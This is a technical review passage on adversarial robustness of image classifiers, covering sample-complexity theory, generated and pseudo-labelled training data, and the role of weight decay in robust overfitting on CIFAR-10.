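Adding training images gives a network information that changing its width cannot. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that in a simple problem, a shortage of examples alone can make every possible classifier vulnerable to attack, even when clean accuracy is already high.

They started from the robust generalisation gap on CIFAR-10, where a Wide ResNet fitted the whole training set under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%. Robust overfitting probably caused some of the gap, but early stopping alone cannot close it, since Rice and colleagues' similar network reached only 56.8% accuracy under attack at its best checkpoint.

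### The Gaussian model

In Schmidt and colleagues' main model, an example *x* is a list of *d* numbers with a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The positive class is centred on an unknown vector θ and the negative class on −θ:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

Here *g* is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, separately for each number, and σ sets its strength. The length of θ is √*d*, so its entries have a typical size of 1.

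The simplest way to learn from one example is to multiply it by its label and use the result as the weights *w* of a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of the weighted sum ⟨*w*, *x*⟩. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this classifier very probably has a clean error of 1% or less if σ is at most a constant times *d*^(1/4). Each number in *x* predicts the class poorly by itself, but the contributions of θ add up over thousands of numbers while the noise mostly cancels out.

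An attack does not cancel out. Suppose the weights have length 1. As in logistic regression, the worst perturbation lowers the score for the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε‖*w*‖₁. Before the attack, that score varies between examples with mean ⟨*w*, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ. The attack succeeds when the score is below ε‖*w*‖₁, so

$$\text{robust error} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\|w\|_1 - \langle w,\theta\rangle}{\sigma}\right)$$

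where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal number is below *z*. Setting ε to zero gives the clean error.

### A worked example

Take 10,000 dimensions, a θ whose entries are all 1, noise of 5 and a budget of 0.25. With one training example, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Each squared entry of the example averages 1 + 25 = 26, so its length is about √260,000, or 510.
2. Its product with θ is about 10,000. After rescaling the weights to length 1, ⟨*w*, θ⟩ is 10,000/510, or 19.6.
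3. This is 3.92 times the noise, which gives a clean error of about 0.004%.
4. The entries have an average absolute size of 4.07, so ‖*w*‖₁ is about 40,700/510, or 79.8. The attack therefore removes 0.25 × 79.8, or just under 20.
5. Since 20 is slightly more than 19.6, the attack defeats the classifier on slightly more than half of new examples.

With more training examples, the learner multiplies each by its label and averages them, which reduces the noise in the weights.

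| Training examples | Mean score, ⟨*w*, θ⟩ | Removed by attack | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.61 | 19.95 | 0.004% | 53% |
| 2 | 27.22 | 19.96 | below 0.00001% | 7% |
| 4 | 37.14 | 19.98 | practically zero | 0.03% |

These are typical values. With a single training example, the robust error can easily shift by eight points in either direction depending on which example is drawn.

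A classifier that almost never errs on clean inputs can thus have a robust error above 50%, which is worse than always giving the same answer. More examples help by aligning the weights better with θ, while the attack removes nearly the same amount regardless of the number of examples.

The classifier resists attack on its own training data in all three cases. With one training example, the score on that example is 510, so an attack that lowers it by 20 does not change the prediction. The robust generalisation gap falls from 53 points to 7 and then to almost zero, entirely because robust test accuracy improves.

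### Why the number grows with dimension

The mean score after *n* examples is about √*d* · √(*n*/(*n* + σ²)). While the noise is large compared with the entries of θ, the attack removes about 0.8ε√*d*. The classifier therefore starts to resist the attack on most examples when

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}} > 0.8\,\epsilon$$

For a small budget, this requires roughly 0.64ε²σ² examples, which is one example in the case above. The maximum noise σ that still allows learning from one example on clean data grows as *d*^(1/4). At that noise level, σ² grows as √*d*, and so does the number of examples needed for robustness.

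Multiplying the dimension by 16, to 160,000, and doubling the noise to 10 confirms this. One example still gives a clean error of about 0.003%, but the robust error rises above 99.99%. Four examples lower the robust error to 55%, close to the 53% that one example gave in the smaller problem.

Schmidt and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound with this growth rate. The averaging classifier reaches a robust error of 1% or less with a number of examples proportional to ε²√*d*, for budgets up to 1/4. At very small budgets, below *d*^(−1/4)/4, one example is enough. Conversely, when σ is a suitable constant times *d*^(1/4), no learning method can do much better than a robust error of 50% on average if *n* is below a constant times

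$$\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

This lower bound covers neural networks of any size and any training method. The argument compares what a learner can infer with what an attacker can hide:

- After *n* examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is the average of the label-multiplied examples, shrunk towards zero by a factor of *n*/(*n* + σ²).
- If no entry of this estimate is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every positive example and add it to every negative one.
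- Given what the learner has seen, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

The same perturbation works against every learning method. This may be one reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks, as Szegedy and colleagues observed.

These bounds describe how the required number of examples grows, but they are far too loose to predict the number itself. With the explicit constants in the proof, the upper bound is 400 examples at this dimension and budget, and it holds only for noise up to 0.31. The averaging classifier needed four examples with noise of 5. The lower bound is even weaker in this case, at 0.02 examples. With noise kept at half of *d*^(1/4), it would not rule out learning from a single example until the dimension reached about 90 million.

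The lower bound also assumes that the learner knows nothing about θ in advance except the distribution it was drawn from. A learner that knew all of θ's entries were equal could average over the 10,000 numbers and need far fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues similarly note that convolutional layers already build in some prior knowledge about images, and that adding more might reduce the data needed.

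In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) build on the Gaussian model to argue that on the order of √*d* unlabelled examples could make up the difference between clean and robust learning. But in *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) warn that most formal results in this area rely on simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions.

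### Black-and-white inputs

In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, the Bernoulli model, robustness does not necessarily require more data. Each class has a pattern of +1s and −1s, and one class's pattern is the other's with every sign flipped. Each coordinate of an input is also +1 or −1, and it matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ, independently of the other coordinates.

With 10,000 inputs and τ = 0.125, 62.5% of the inputs match on average. A linear classifier that learns from one example has a clean error of at most about 0.8%, but linear classifiers are again vulnerable. Even one that uses the exact pattern scores only 2τ*d*, or 2,500, on average, and an attack with budget ε lowers that score by 10,000ε, so the attack defeats it on most examples once ε exceeds about 0.25, however much data there is. At the smaller budgets where a linear classifier can be robust, learning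 a robust one again takes about √*d* examples, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Rounding every input to the nearer of +1 and −1 before classifying removes the difficulty. An attack with a budget below 1 cannot change the sign of any input, so rounding undoes it. With rounding, the classifier learned from one example has the same error with and without the attack.

Most pixels in MNIST's handwritten digits are almost black or almost white, so rounding each pixel to one or the other should make a network more robust. Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with fixed filters that mimic this rounding, and the network needed far fewer training images to reach good robust accuracy. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the filters made the network nearly as robust as the best methods of the time, with no other changes to the network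 or its training. The filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixel values vary much more. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method, or a given amount of data, will be enough for colour photographs.

### Training on parts of real datasets

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each subset had the same class proportions as the full set. Every larger subset contained the smaller ones, so each comparison showed the effect of adding images. They trained with PGD and tested with a 20-step PGD attack.

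For each subset size and test budget, they reported the best result from several training budgets and, on SVHN, two network sizes. The curves therefore show roughly the best result each amount of data allowed, rather than the performance of one fixed training setup. On MNIST, they also used weight decay to keep the network from overfitting the smallest subsets.

On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took far more training images than reaching the same accuracy on clean images. Only SVHN, with more than 600,000 training images, was large enough to show where both kinds of accuracy level off. Accuracy on clean images levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. A dataset large enough for ordinary training may therefore be too small for adversarial training.

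CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this may be too few to train a standard convolutional network robustly. The experiment supports this but cannot show how many would be enough. It also predates the discovery of robust overfitting and does not separate results at the best checkpoint from results at the last. Some of the benefit of extra images might therefore come from a smaller drop in robust accuracy late in training.

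### A widening gap between two kinds of training

Two papers from 2020 that appear to contradict these results both measure performance on clean test data. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares two models trained on the same examples, one normally and one adversarially. Its "cross generalization gap" is the clean test loss of the adversarially trained model minus that of the normally trained one. The gap does not include training loss or performance under attack.

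They study a linear classifier on Gaussian data with a loss of −*y*⟨*w*, *x*⟩, limiting each weight to between −*W* and *W*. This loss rewards large scores without limit, so the best weights usually lie at the ends of the allowed range. With a single input, let *u* be the average of *yx* over the training examples. Adversarial training then minimises

$$-wu + \epsilon|w|$$

The solution is *w* = *W* if *u* is above ε, −*W* if it is below −ε, and 0 in between. Adversarial training therefore gives an input zero weight unless its average is larger in magnitude than the budget ε, while normal training always uses the input.

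The table shows results for this solution with classes centred on +1 and −1, noise of 2 and *W* = 1. Lower losses are better, and the best possible loss is −1.

| Training examples | Normal training | Adversarial, ε = 0.9 | Cross gap, ε = 0.9 | Adversarial, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.383 | −0.349 | 0.034 | −0.296 |
| 4 | −0.683 | −0.511 | 0.172 | −0.302 |
| 25 | −0.988 | −0.599 | 0.389 | −0.106 |
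| 100 | −1.000 | −0.691 | 0.309 | −0.006 |
| 400 | −1.000 | −0.841 | 0.159 | 0.000 |

At a budget of 0.9, the cross gap grows more than tenfold between 1 and 25 examples, even though the adversarially trained classifier keeps improving. The gap widens because the normally trained classifier improves faster, and it shrinks again once that classifier has little room left to improve. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap rises and then falls whenever the budget is below the class mean. The rise lasts longer as the budget gets closer to the mean. If the budget is above the mean, the gap keeps growing toward a limit.

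The formula in their proof differs from the solution above only when *u* is positive but smaller than ε. It then sets the weight to −*W* instead of 0, and −*W* gives the highest worst-case loss of any allowed weight. For example, with *u* = 0.5, ε = 1 and *W* = 1, a weight of −1 gives a worst-case loss of 1.5, while a weight of 0 gives a loss of 0. Correcting this halves their gap at every training set size but does not change where the gap rises and falls.

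Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, measured a similar gap on CIFAR-10, using clean test error instead of loss. They trained 40-layer Wide ResNets with a width factor of 2 on 1,250 to 50,000 images, using budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. The gap between adversarial and normal training shrank as the number of images grew. But with only about 100 images, adversarial training could give slightly lower error than normal training. So the gap must have opened between about 100 and 1,250 images before it shrank, as in Chen and colleagues' case with a small budget.

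They illustrate a possible cause with a function shaped like a staircase. A straight line through the middle of the steps predicts most points well and takes few examples to learn. Adversarial training also requires the prediction to stay flat around each point, so the model has to learn the steps. With few examples, it predicts poorly where it has seen no data, but with enough examples it predicts better than a normally trained model. The best predictor in this problem is both accurate and robust, so the initial loss of accuracy comes only from a lack of data.

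### When more data raises the clean loss

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, make a stronger claim. They measure the clean test loss of the adversarially trained model on its own, so an increase means that the model really has become worse on clean data. For the same linear problem, they describe three cases:

- With a weak attack, more data always helps.
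- With a medium attack, whose budget is slightly below the class mean, the loss falls, rises and falls again.
- With a strong attack, whose budget is at or above the mean, the loss eventually rises for good.

The proof uses the same incorrect formula, and here the correction changes the conclusion. With the right weights, the loss falls steadily with more examples at every budget below the mean, so the double descent under a medium attack disappears. The harm from a strong attack remains, as the last column of the table shows. The loss falls slightly between one and four examples and then rises towards zero, the loss of a classifier that ignores its input.

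With class means of +1 and −1, an attacker with a budget of 1.5 can move both classes to the same centre. No classifier can then do better than chance under attack, so ignoring the input is a sensible response. More data only makes it clearer that the input is useless for robust classification. The usual budget on CIFAR-10, 8/255, is very different. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, notes that changes of this size do not alter what an image shows.

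Min and colleagues' second theorem does not depend on the faulty formula, but it also involves a very strong attack. Its data points lie in two rows, one for each class, and the classifier's boundary can have a different height at every position along the rows. When the budget exceeds the distance between the rows, protecting a training point means moving the boundary past the opposite row, so the classifier misclassifies the point directly across from it. Each new position in the training set adds another such mistake, so clean error rises with every example. If the budget is smaller than this distance, clean error is zero for any number of examples.

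The best evidence that more data can hurt under a medium attack comes from their simulations with other losses. In one, they counted mistakes instead of using the linear loss, on one-dimensional Gaussian data with class means of +1 and −1 and noise of 1. At budgets between 0.7 and 1.0, the error first rose and then fell as they added examples. In another, they used a support vector machine, a classifier fitted to leave a wide margin between the classes, on two-dimensional data. At a budget of 0.7, the loss increased with more examples, even though the class means were 1 in each dimension. The problems are tiny and none of the results concern robust test accuracy, so they do not contradict Schmidt and colleagues.

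### The gap between training and test data

Hayes measured a gap between training and test data, though again in clean loss. This gap matters for privacy because it can help an attacker work out whether a particular image was in the training set. For the linear problem, the gap under normal training shrinks with the number of examples *n* as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,e^{-n\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where μ is the class mean. Under adversarial training with a budget below μ, the exponent contains (μ − ε)² instead of μ², so the gap closes more slowly, especially when the budget is close to the mean. Hayes also uses Chen and colleagues' formula for the weights, but this exponent is the same after the correction.

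Hayes found the same pattern in ResNet-18s trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8/255 for adversarial training. With a few hundred images, the gap was no larger under adversarial training than under normal training. Adding images reduced the gap under both kinds of training, but much faster under normal training. Hayes cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Rice and colleagues saw robust overfitting under the same schedule, so part of the remaining gap may have opened late in training.

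## Adding unlabelled and generated images

If CIFAR-10 has too few images for robust learning, as Schmidt and colleagues suspected, adding images should help. Labelling hundreds of thousands of photographs by hand is expensive, but *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) argues that robustness hardly needs the labels. A robust network must give the same answer throughout an image's neighbourhood, and it can learn this from unlabelled images. An ordinary classifier gets 96% of clean CIFAR-10 test images right, so its guesses, called pseudo-labels, can replace human labels.

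### Half a million extra photographs

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs gathered through search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of it, but most of the other photographs show nothing from the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues therefore had to find the relevant ones first:

1. They trained a WRN-28-10 to sort images into eleven classes, the ten of CIFAR-10 and "none of these", with a million random photographs as examples of the eleventh.
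2. They removed every near-copy of a CIFAR-10 test image from the collection, which left 65.8 million candidates.
3. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 candidates that the sorting network assigned to it most confidently, 500,000 in all.
4. A second network, trained normally on CIFAR-10 alone, gave each of these images a pseudo-label.
5. They trained a new WRN-28-10 with TRADES on both sets, filling each batch with 128 CIFAR-10 images and 128 new ones.

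The new set is ten times as large as CIFAR-10, so splitting each batch equally between the two makes each original image appear ten times as often as each added one.

The network that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra images had a robust accuracy of 62.5% under a tuned PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. They also trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 alone, which overfitted and reached only 54.1% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint. The network with the extra images showed no late fall in robust accuracy. In ordinary training, the same extra images raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points and gave no robustness.

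In the Gaussian model, wrong pseudo-labels do less harm than one might expect because adding examples can compensate for them. If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, two thirds of the examples pull the learner's average towards the true class centre and one third pull it away, so the useful signal shrinks to a third of its size. The noise still averages out as examples are added, so nine times as many examples make up for the weaker signal, and none of them needs a human label. With 4% of the labels wrong, 18% more examples are enough.

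SVHN's 531,000 extra training images come with true labels, so pseudo-labels can be compared with them directly. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels, so the extra images gave nearly all of the improvement even without their true labels.

The added images have to be relevant. Carmon and colleagues replaced part of the 500,000 with random photographs and trained a smaller network, a WRN-40-2. The network did about as well with 80% relevant images as with the original set, and it still gained noticeably with 50%, but using only random photographs produced almost no gain.

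Adding 100,000 images gave about half the gain of adding 500,000. Carmon and colleagues thought the benefit would probably level off near 500,000 for their network and training time. However, they warned against extrapolating because they had not retuned the training for each amount, and a network trained with 40,000 extra images did worse than the published network trained without any extra images.

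### Fluctuation or overfitting?

Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 and the same 500,000 images. The best checkpoint had a robust error of 40.2%, compared with 46.7% without the extra images. But the error averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs, 6.9 points higher than at the best checkpoint, so robust overfitting seems to have returned.

They attribute most of this difference to fluctuation. The robust test error varied over a range of almost 10 points from epoch to epoch, even after the training error had settled, and its standard deviation over the last five epochs was 4.3 points. The smoothed curve was fairly flat.

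Clean error supports their interpretation. In their ordinary CIFAR-10 runs, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose. In these runs, it rose from 17.2% at the best checkpoint to an average of 23.0% at the end, so the late checkpoints were worse at classifying images in general.

The 40.2% error rate is still a real result, because an error rate measured on 10,000 test images is accurate to about half a point. The fluctuation is between successive versions of the network, so early stopping remains useful even without steady overfitting. Extra photographs do not always make training this erratic. Carmon and colleagues used a larger network, TRADES and a learning rate that fell smoothly to zero, and their robust accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points either way over three runs.

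Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found a clearer effect on the learning curve. Their WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone overfitted soon after the learning-rate cut, but adding 500,000 pseudo-labelled photographs eliminated the overfitting. Averaging the weights over training did not eliminate it alone, because the earlier, better weights have less and less influence on a running average.

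### Images from a generator

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures, and many problems have no such collection to begin with. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used a generative model instead, a network that learns to produce new images resembling its training set. They trained it on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images alone, pseudo-labelled its output with an ordinary classifier, and then minimised

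$$\alpha\, L_{\text{real}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{generated}}$$

where each *L* is the average loss under attack and α is the share of real images in a batch.

It is not obvious why generated images should help, since the generator is trained only on images that the classifier could also use. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound covers every learning method, including one that first trains a generator on the same examples, so generated images cannot make up for information that the training set lacks. If they help, ordinary adversarial training must leave some of the information in the 50,000 images unused, or the generator must have useful assumptions about images built into it.

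Adding unlabelled or generated images improves robust accuracy a great deal. The best generator was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. With a million images from the diffusion model DDPM, the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 rose from 57.1% to 63.6%. The same architecture had reached 65.9% with extra real photographs, so generated images gave about three quarters of that gain. Rebuffi and colleagues raised the figure to 64.2% by also pasting parts of images into one another, and 100 million generated images brought it to 66.1%, slightly above the result with real photographs.

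### The gap and the drop as images are added

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* measured overfitting at each training set size, using images generated by a newer diffusion model, EDM. Each WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs of 50,000 images, regardless of how many images were available. In the runs with generated images, 30% of the images in each epoch were real. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent.

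| Generated images | Best epoch | Best | Final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.15 |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05 | 64.05 | 0.00 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.02 |

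The drop from best to final accuracy was almost gone at 200,000 images and entirely gone at 500,000. Over the whole table, final accuracy rose by 19 points and best accuracy by 10, so about half of the gain in final accuracy came from avoiding overfitting. The rest came from better learning, which early stopping could not have provided.

The robust generalisation gap shrank because robust training accuracy fell and robust test accuracy rose. The paper reports a gap of nearly 60 points without generated images. This is slightly too high, because final robust test accuracy under PGD was 46.5%, so the gap could be at most 53.5 points.

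Less repetition of the real images probably explains part of the change. The network sees each real image 400 times without generated images, and 120 times when real images make up 30% of the images shown. But this number is the same in every run with generated images, so it cannot explain why the drop shrank from 6.9 points to nothing as the number of generated images rose from 50,000 to 500,000. The larger set changed only how often each generated image was repeated, from 280 times to 28. Variety in the added images therefore matters, as one would expect if the harm comes from memorising individual examples.

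Increasing the number of images a hundredfold from 500,000 raised accuracy by only 1.8 points. The paper attributes this to the network's limited capacity, but the fixed training time must also have limited the gain. Training for 400 epochs draws about 14 million generated images, which leaves most of a set of 50 million unused. When the training time grew from 400 to 2,400 epochs, with 20 million images available and a larger batch, the best accuracy rose from 63.7% to 67.3% and there was still no drop. Without generated images, doubling the training time from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%.

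### Poor and repetitive images

Extra images help only if they add something the training set lacks. Gowal and colleagues compared five sources by training a WRN-28-10 with a million extra images from each. Without extra images, the model reached 54.4% robust accuracy. The crudest source was a Gaussian fitted to the pixels of each class, which produces coloured blurs.

To measure variety, they took 10,000 images from each source and found each image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. With an ideal generator, each group would supply about a third of the neighbours. The table also gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike.

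| Source | Nearest neighbour also generated (%) | FID | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 99.7 | 117.6 | 55.4 |
| VDVAE | 75.9 | 26.4 | 55.5 |
| BigGAN | 70.2 | 13.8 | 56.0 |
| StyleGAN2 | 44.7 | 2.6 | 58.2 |
| DDPM | 41.5 | 3.2 | 60.7 |

Even blurry images helped by 0.9 points when 80% of each batch was real, but they did harm when less than half was real. StyleGAN2 had the lowest FID, but its images helped by 2.6 points less than DDPM's. Gowal and colleagues suspect that StyleGAN2 had memorised some of its training images, in which case its output would partly repeat the classifier's training data. Mixup has the same weakness, because 90% of blended images had their nearest neighbour in the training set.

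Repetition in BigGAN's images causes an early plateau. A network trained only on these images had a robust accuracy of about 95% on new BigGAN images but 43% on real test images. It had learned nearly everything it could from BigGAN images, so another million would have produced little loss and barely changed the weights. With DDPM images, robust accuracy was only 5.7 points lower on real images than on new generated ones. It reached 58.4% on real images, compared with 54.4% after training on real images alone.

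Unrealistic images cause a plateau in another way. Adding more of them teaches the network to classify generated images more reliably, but doesn't reduce their mismatch with real photographs. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* varied realism by changing the number of denoising steps. Five steps gave an FID of 35.5 and a robust accuracy of 57.8%, while 20 steps gave an FID of 1.8 and 63.4%. The 63.4% result used a million EDM images and matched what Gowal and colleagues had obtained with 100 million DDPM images and five times as many epochs.

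A lower FID does not always come with higher robust accuracy. Images generated without a specified class, and labelled afterwards by a classifier, had an FID of 2.0 and gave a robust accuracy of 62.5%. Images generated for a chosen class in ten steps had a worse FID of 2.5 but gave 62.8%, possibly because their labels were more reliable. When Gowal and colleagues used a pseudo-labelling network with an accuracy of 74.5% instead of 95.7%, robust accuracy fell by 2.6 points for a WRN-28-10 and by 3.8 for a WRN-70-16.

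Researchers often keep only the generated images that an ordinary classifier labels most confidently. This removes failed images, but it may also remove unusual ones and make the set more repetitive. Gowal and colleagues filtered the BigGAN and VDVAE images this way but not the DDPM images, so the filter may have contributed to BigGAN's lack of variety. The million EDM images were the most confidently classified fifth of five million, whereas the larger EDM sets were unfiltered, so the sets of one million and five million in the table of drops differ in filtering as well as size.

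*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which studies robustness that can be proved for each image, drew its million images at random from the same five million to avoid such a bias. It also found that a mix with 30% real images worked best. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with 300 million generated images, and found that additional images help more when their quality is higher.

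### Small and large networks on the same images

If a shortage of data limits large networks, their advantage over small ones should grow as images are added. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack or a similar set of attacks. The largest sets of generated images contained 100 million images from DDPM or 50 million from EDM.

| Generator | Network | No generated images | 1 million | Largest set |
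|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | ResNet-18 | 50.64 | – | 58.50 |
| DDPM | WRN-28-10 | 54.44 | 60.73 | 63.38 |
| DDPM | WRN-70-16 | 57.14 | 63.58 | 66.10 |
| EDM | WRN-28-10 | – | 63.35 | 67.17 |
| EDM | WRN-70-16 | – | 65.54 | 70.69 |

The WRN-70-16 led the WRN-28-10 by 2.7 points without generated data, 2.9 with a million DDPM images and 2.7 with 100 million, so the extra data barely changed the larger network's advantage. The ResNet-18 fell further behind the WRN-28-10, with the gap growing from 3.8 to 4.9 points. But with 100 million images, it outperformed a WRN-70-16 trained without generated images, despite having less than a twentieth of the parameters.

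With the better EDM images, the WRN-70-16's lead grew from 2.2 to 3.5 points. The two networks trained for different lengths of time on the largest set, 1,600 and 2,000 epochs, but in a separate run, 400 more epochs at that stage improved a WRN-28-10 by less than 0.1 points. The lead also grew on CIFAR-100, from 3.0 to 3.8 points, but stayed at 1.2 points under an L2 attack on CIFAR-10. More data thus seems to help the larger network more in some settings, by about a point. This may not be due to width, because the WRN-70-16 is also much deeper.

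Adding real photographs, by contrast, seems to shrink the advantage of a wider network, though the evidence is less reliable. Without extra images, Rice and colleagues put a Wide ResNet's error about 3.5 points below a ResNet-18's. With the 500,000 photographs, they compared 40.2% for their ResNet-18 with 38.5% for Carmon and colleagues' Wide ResNet, a difference of 1.7 points. Carmon and colleagues' own figure of 37.5% would make the difference 2.7 points. The two groups also trained their networks differently.

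On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, five million generated images added 0.9 points for a ResNet-152 but only 0.2 for a ResNet-50. Gowal and colleagues see this as support for their theory that a network with enough capacity can learn from an imperfect generator, provided the generated images cover the whole range of real ones. A smaller network has to trade off fitting the real images against fitting the unrealistic ones.

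Extra data may also change how a wide network should be trained. Wu and colleagues found that a network with a width factor of 10 needed a TRADES penalty of 18 when trained on CIFAR-10 alone. With a million EDM-generated images, a WRN-28-10 had the highest robust accuracy at a penalty of 5 and slightly lower accuracy at penalties from 6 to 8.

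## Weight decay from too little to too much

Extra images reduce robust overfitting by giving the network more to learn from. Weight decay instead shrinks the network's weights slightly at every training step. Because the networks used on CIFAR-10 contain batch normalisation, the textbook reason for using weight decay does not hold for most of their layers. That reason is that small weights make a simpler function, which cannot fit individual training images so closely.

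### Weight decay as a learning rate

Batch normalisation rescales the input to each unit so that it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the batch of images. Doubling all the weights that feed into a unit therefore changes nothing, because the normalisation halves the result again. A penalty on the size of such weights cannot make the function simpler, as van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, pointed out, but it does change how fast the network learns. For plain gradient descent, the argument goes as follows:

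1. Let *g* be the length of the gradient when the weights *w* have length 1. If the weights are longer, the gradient is shorter in proportion, *g*/‖*w*‖.
2. A step with learning rate η then moves the weights by η*g*/‖*w*‖² as a share of their own length. Only this relative step matters, because only the direction of the weights affects the predictions.
3. Rescaling the weights does not change the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to them and every step makes them slightly longer. Weight decay makes them shorter.
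4. The two effects balance when ‖*w*‖² = *g*√(η/2λ).

At that length, the relative step is

$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

*Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same formula. Van Laarhoven writes √(η/λ) instead, which would mean that stronger weight decay slows learning. This must be a slip, because Van Laarhoven argues the opposite, and the formulas in that paper for the step and the length of the weights give √(ηλ), apart from a constant.

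With the usual learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step changes the weights by 1% of their length. Reducing the weight decay to 0.0001 lowers this to 0.45%, the same as reducing the learning rate to 0.02 would. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing and the relative change per step shrinks towards zero.

Experiments with ordinary training support this account. Van Laarhoven trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of η and λ, and test error was roughly the same wherever the product ηλ was the same. When he rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, λ hardly mattered unless it was very large. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs without weight decay, but stayed roughly constant within each stage of the schedule when weight decay was used.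 Copying the effective learning rates from a run with weight decay into a run without it recovered almost all of the benefit of weight decay. According to *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), Li and Arora showed that an exponentially increasing learning rate can replace weight decay for weights of this kind.

The account does not cover the last layer, which produces the class scores. *FixNorm* (2021) points out that no normalisation follows this layer and that applying weight decay to it makes a clear difference. Smaller weights in this layer mean smaller scores and a less confident network, so weight decay does limit how closely the network can fit its labels here.

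Rice and colleagues suspected that robust overfitting begins once the learning rate falls below some threshold. If that threshold applies to the relative step, overfitting should start earlier with weak weight decay and later with strong weight decay. One could test this by raising η and lowering λ so that their product stays the same, then checking whether overfitting still starts at the same epoch. None of the adversarial training experiments below does this.

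### From 0.0005 to 5

Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six strengths of weight decay: 0.0005, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 5. With the weaker settings, up to about 0.1, robust test error rose late in training as usual. With the strongest settings, the training and test curves coincided and the late rise disappeared, but the network fitted even its training images badly and ended with a higher robust test error. No intermediate setting prevented the late rise without also worsening the fit.

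Weight decay hardly affected the best checkpoint. With the best setting, its robust error was 46.4%, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary recipe.

It is unclear how much weight decay helped at the end of training, because the preprint gives the final robust error as 55.2% in the main text and 51.4% in an appendix. It also gives two best settings, 0.005 in a figure caption and 0.05 in the text. The published version by Rice and colleagues still has the 55.2% figure and both settings.

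There is some evidence for both 55.2% and 51.4%. The appendix gives the drop as 8.8 points, which is the difference between 55.2% and 46.4%. But the text calls weight decay the best of the explicit penalties, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights ended at 53.0%, so weight decay could be the best only if it ended at 51.4%.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on the same 200-epoch schedule ended with a robust error of 57%. Tuning the weight decay therefore lowered the final error by about 2 points or about 6, depending on which baseline is used. The tuned error of 51.4% is still well above the 46.9% that Rice and colleagues reached by stopping early.

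The ℓ1 penalty on the weights followed the same pattern over four strengths. The two weakest led to robust overfitting, and the two strongest closed the gap by making the model fit the training data less closely. The best checkpoint with this penalty, at 48.6% robust error, was worse than the best checkpoint without it.

### Small changes in the usual range

Most settings in that sweep were five or ten times the previous one, so the sweep was too coarse to show what happens among the values people use. Few people had treated the choice of weight decay as important when Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, looked up the values used in 21 published methods. Nine methods used 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001.

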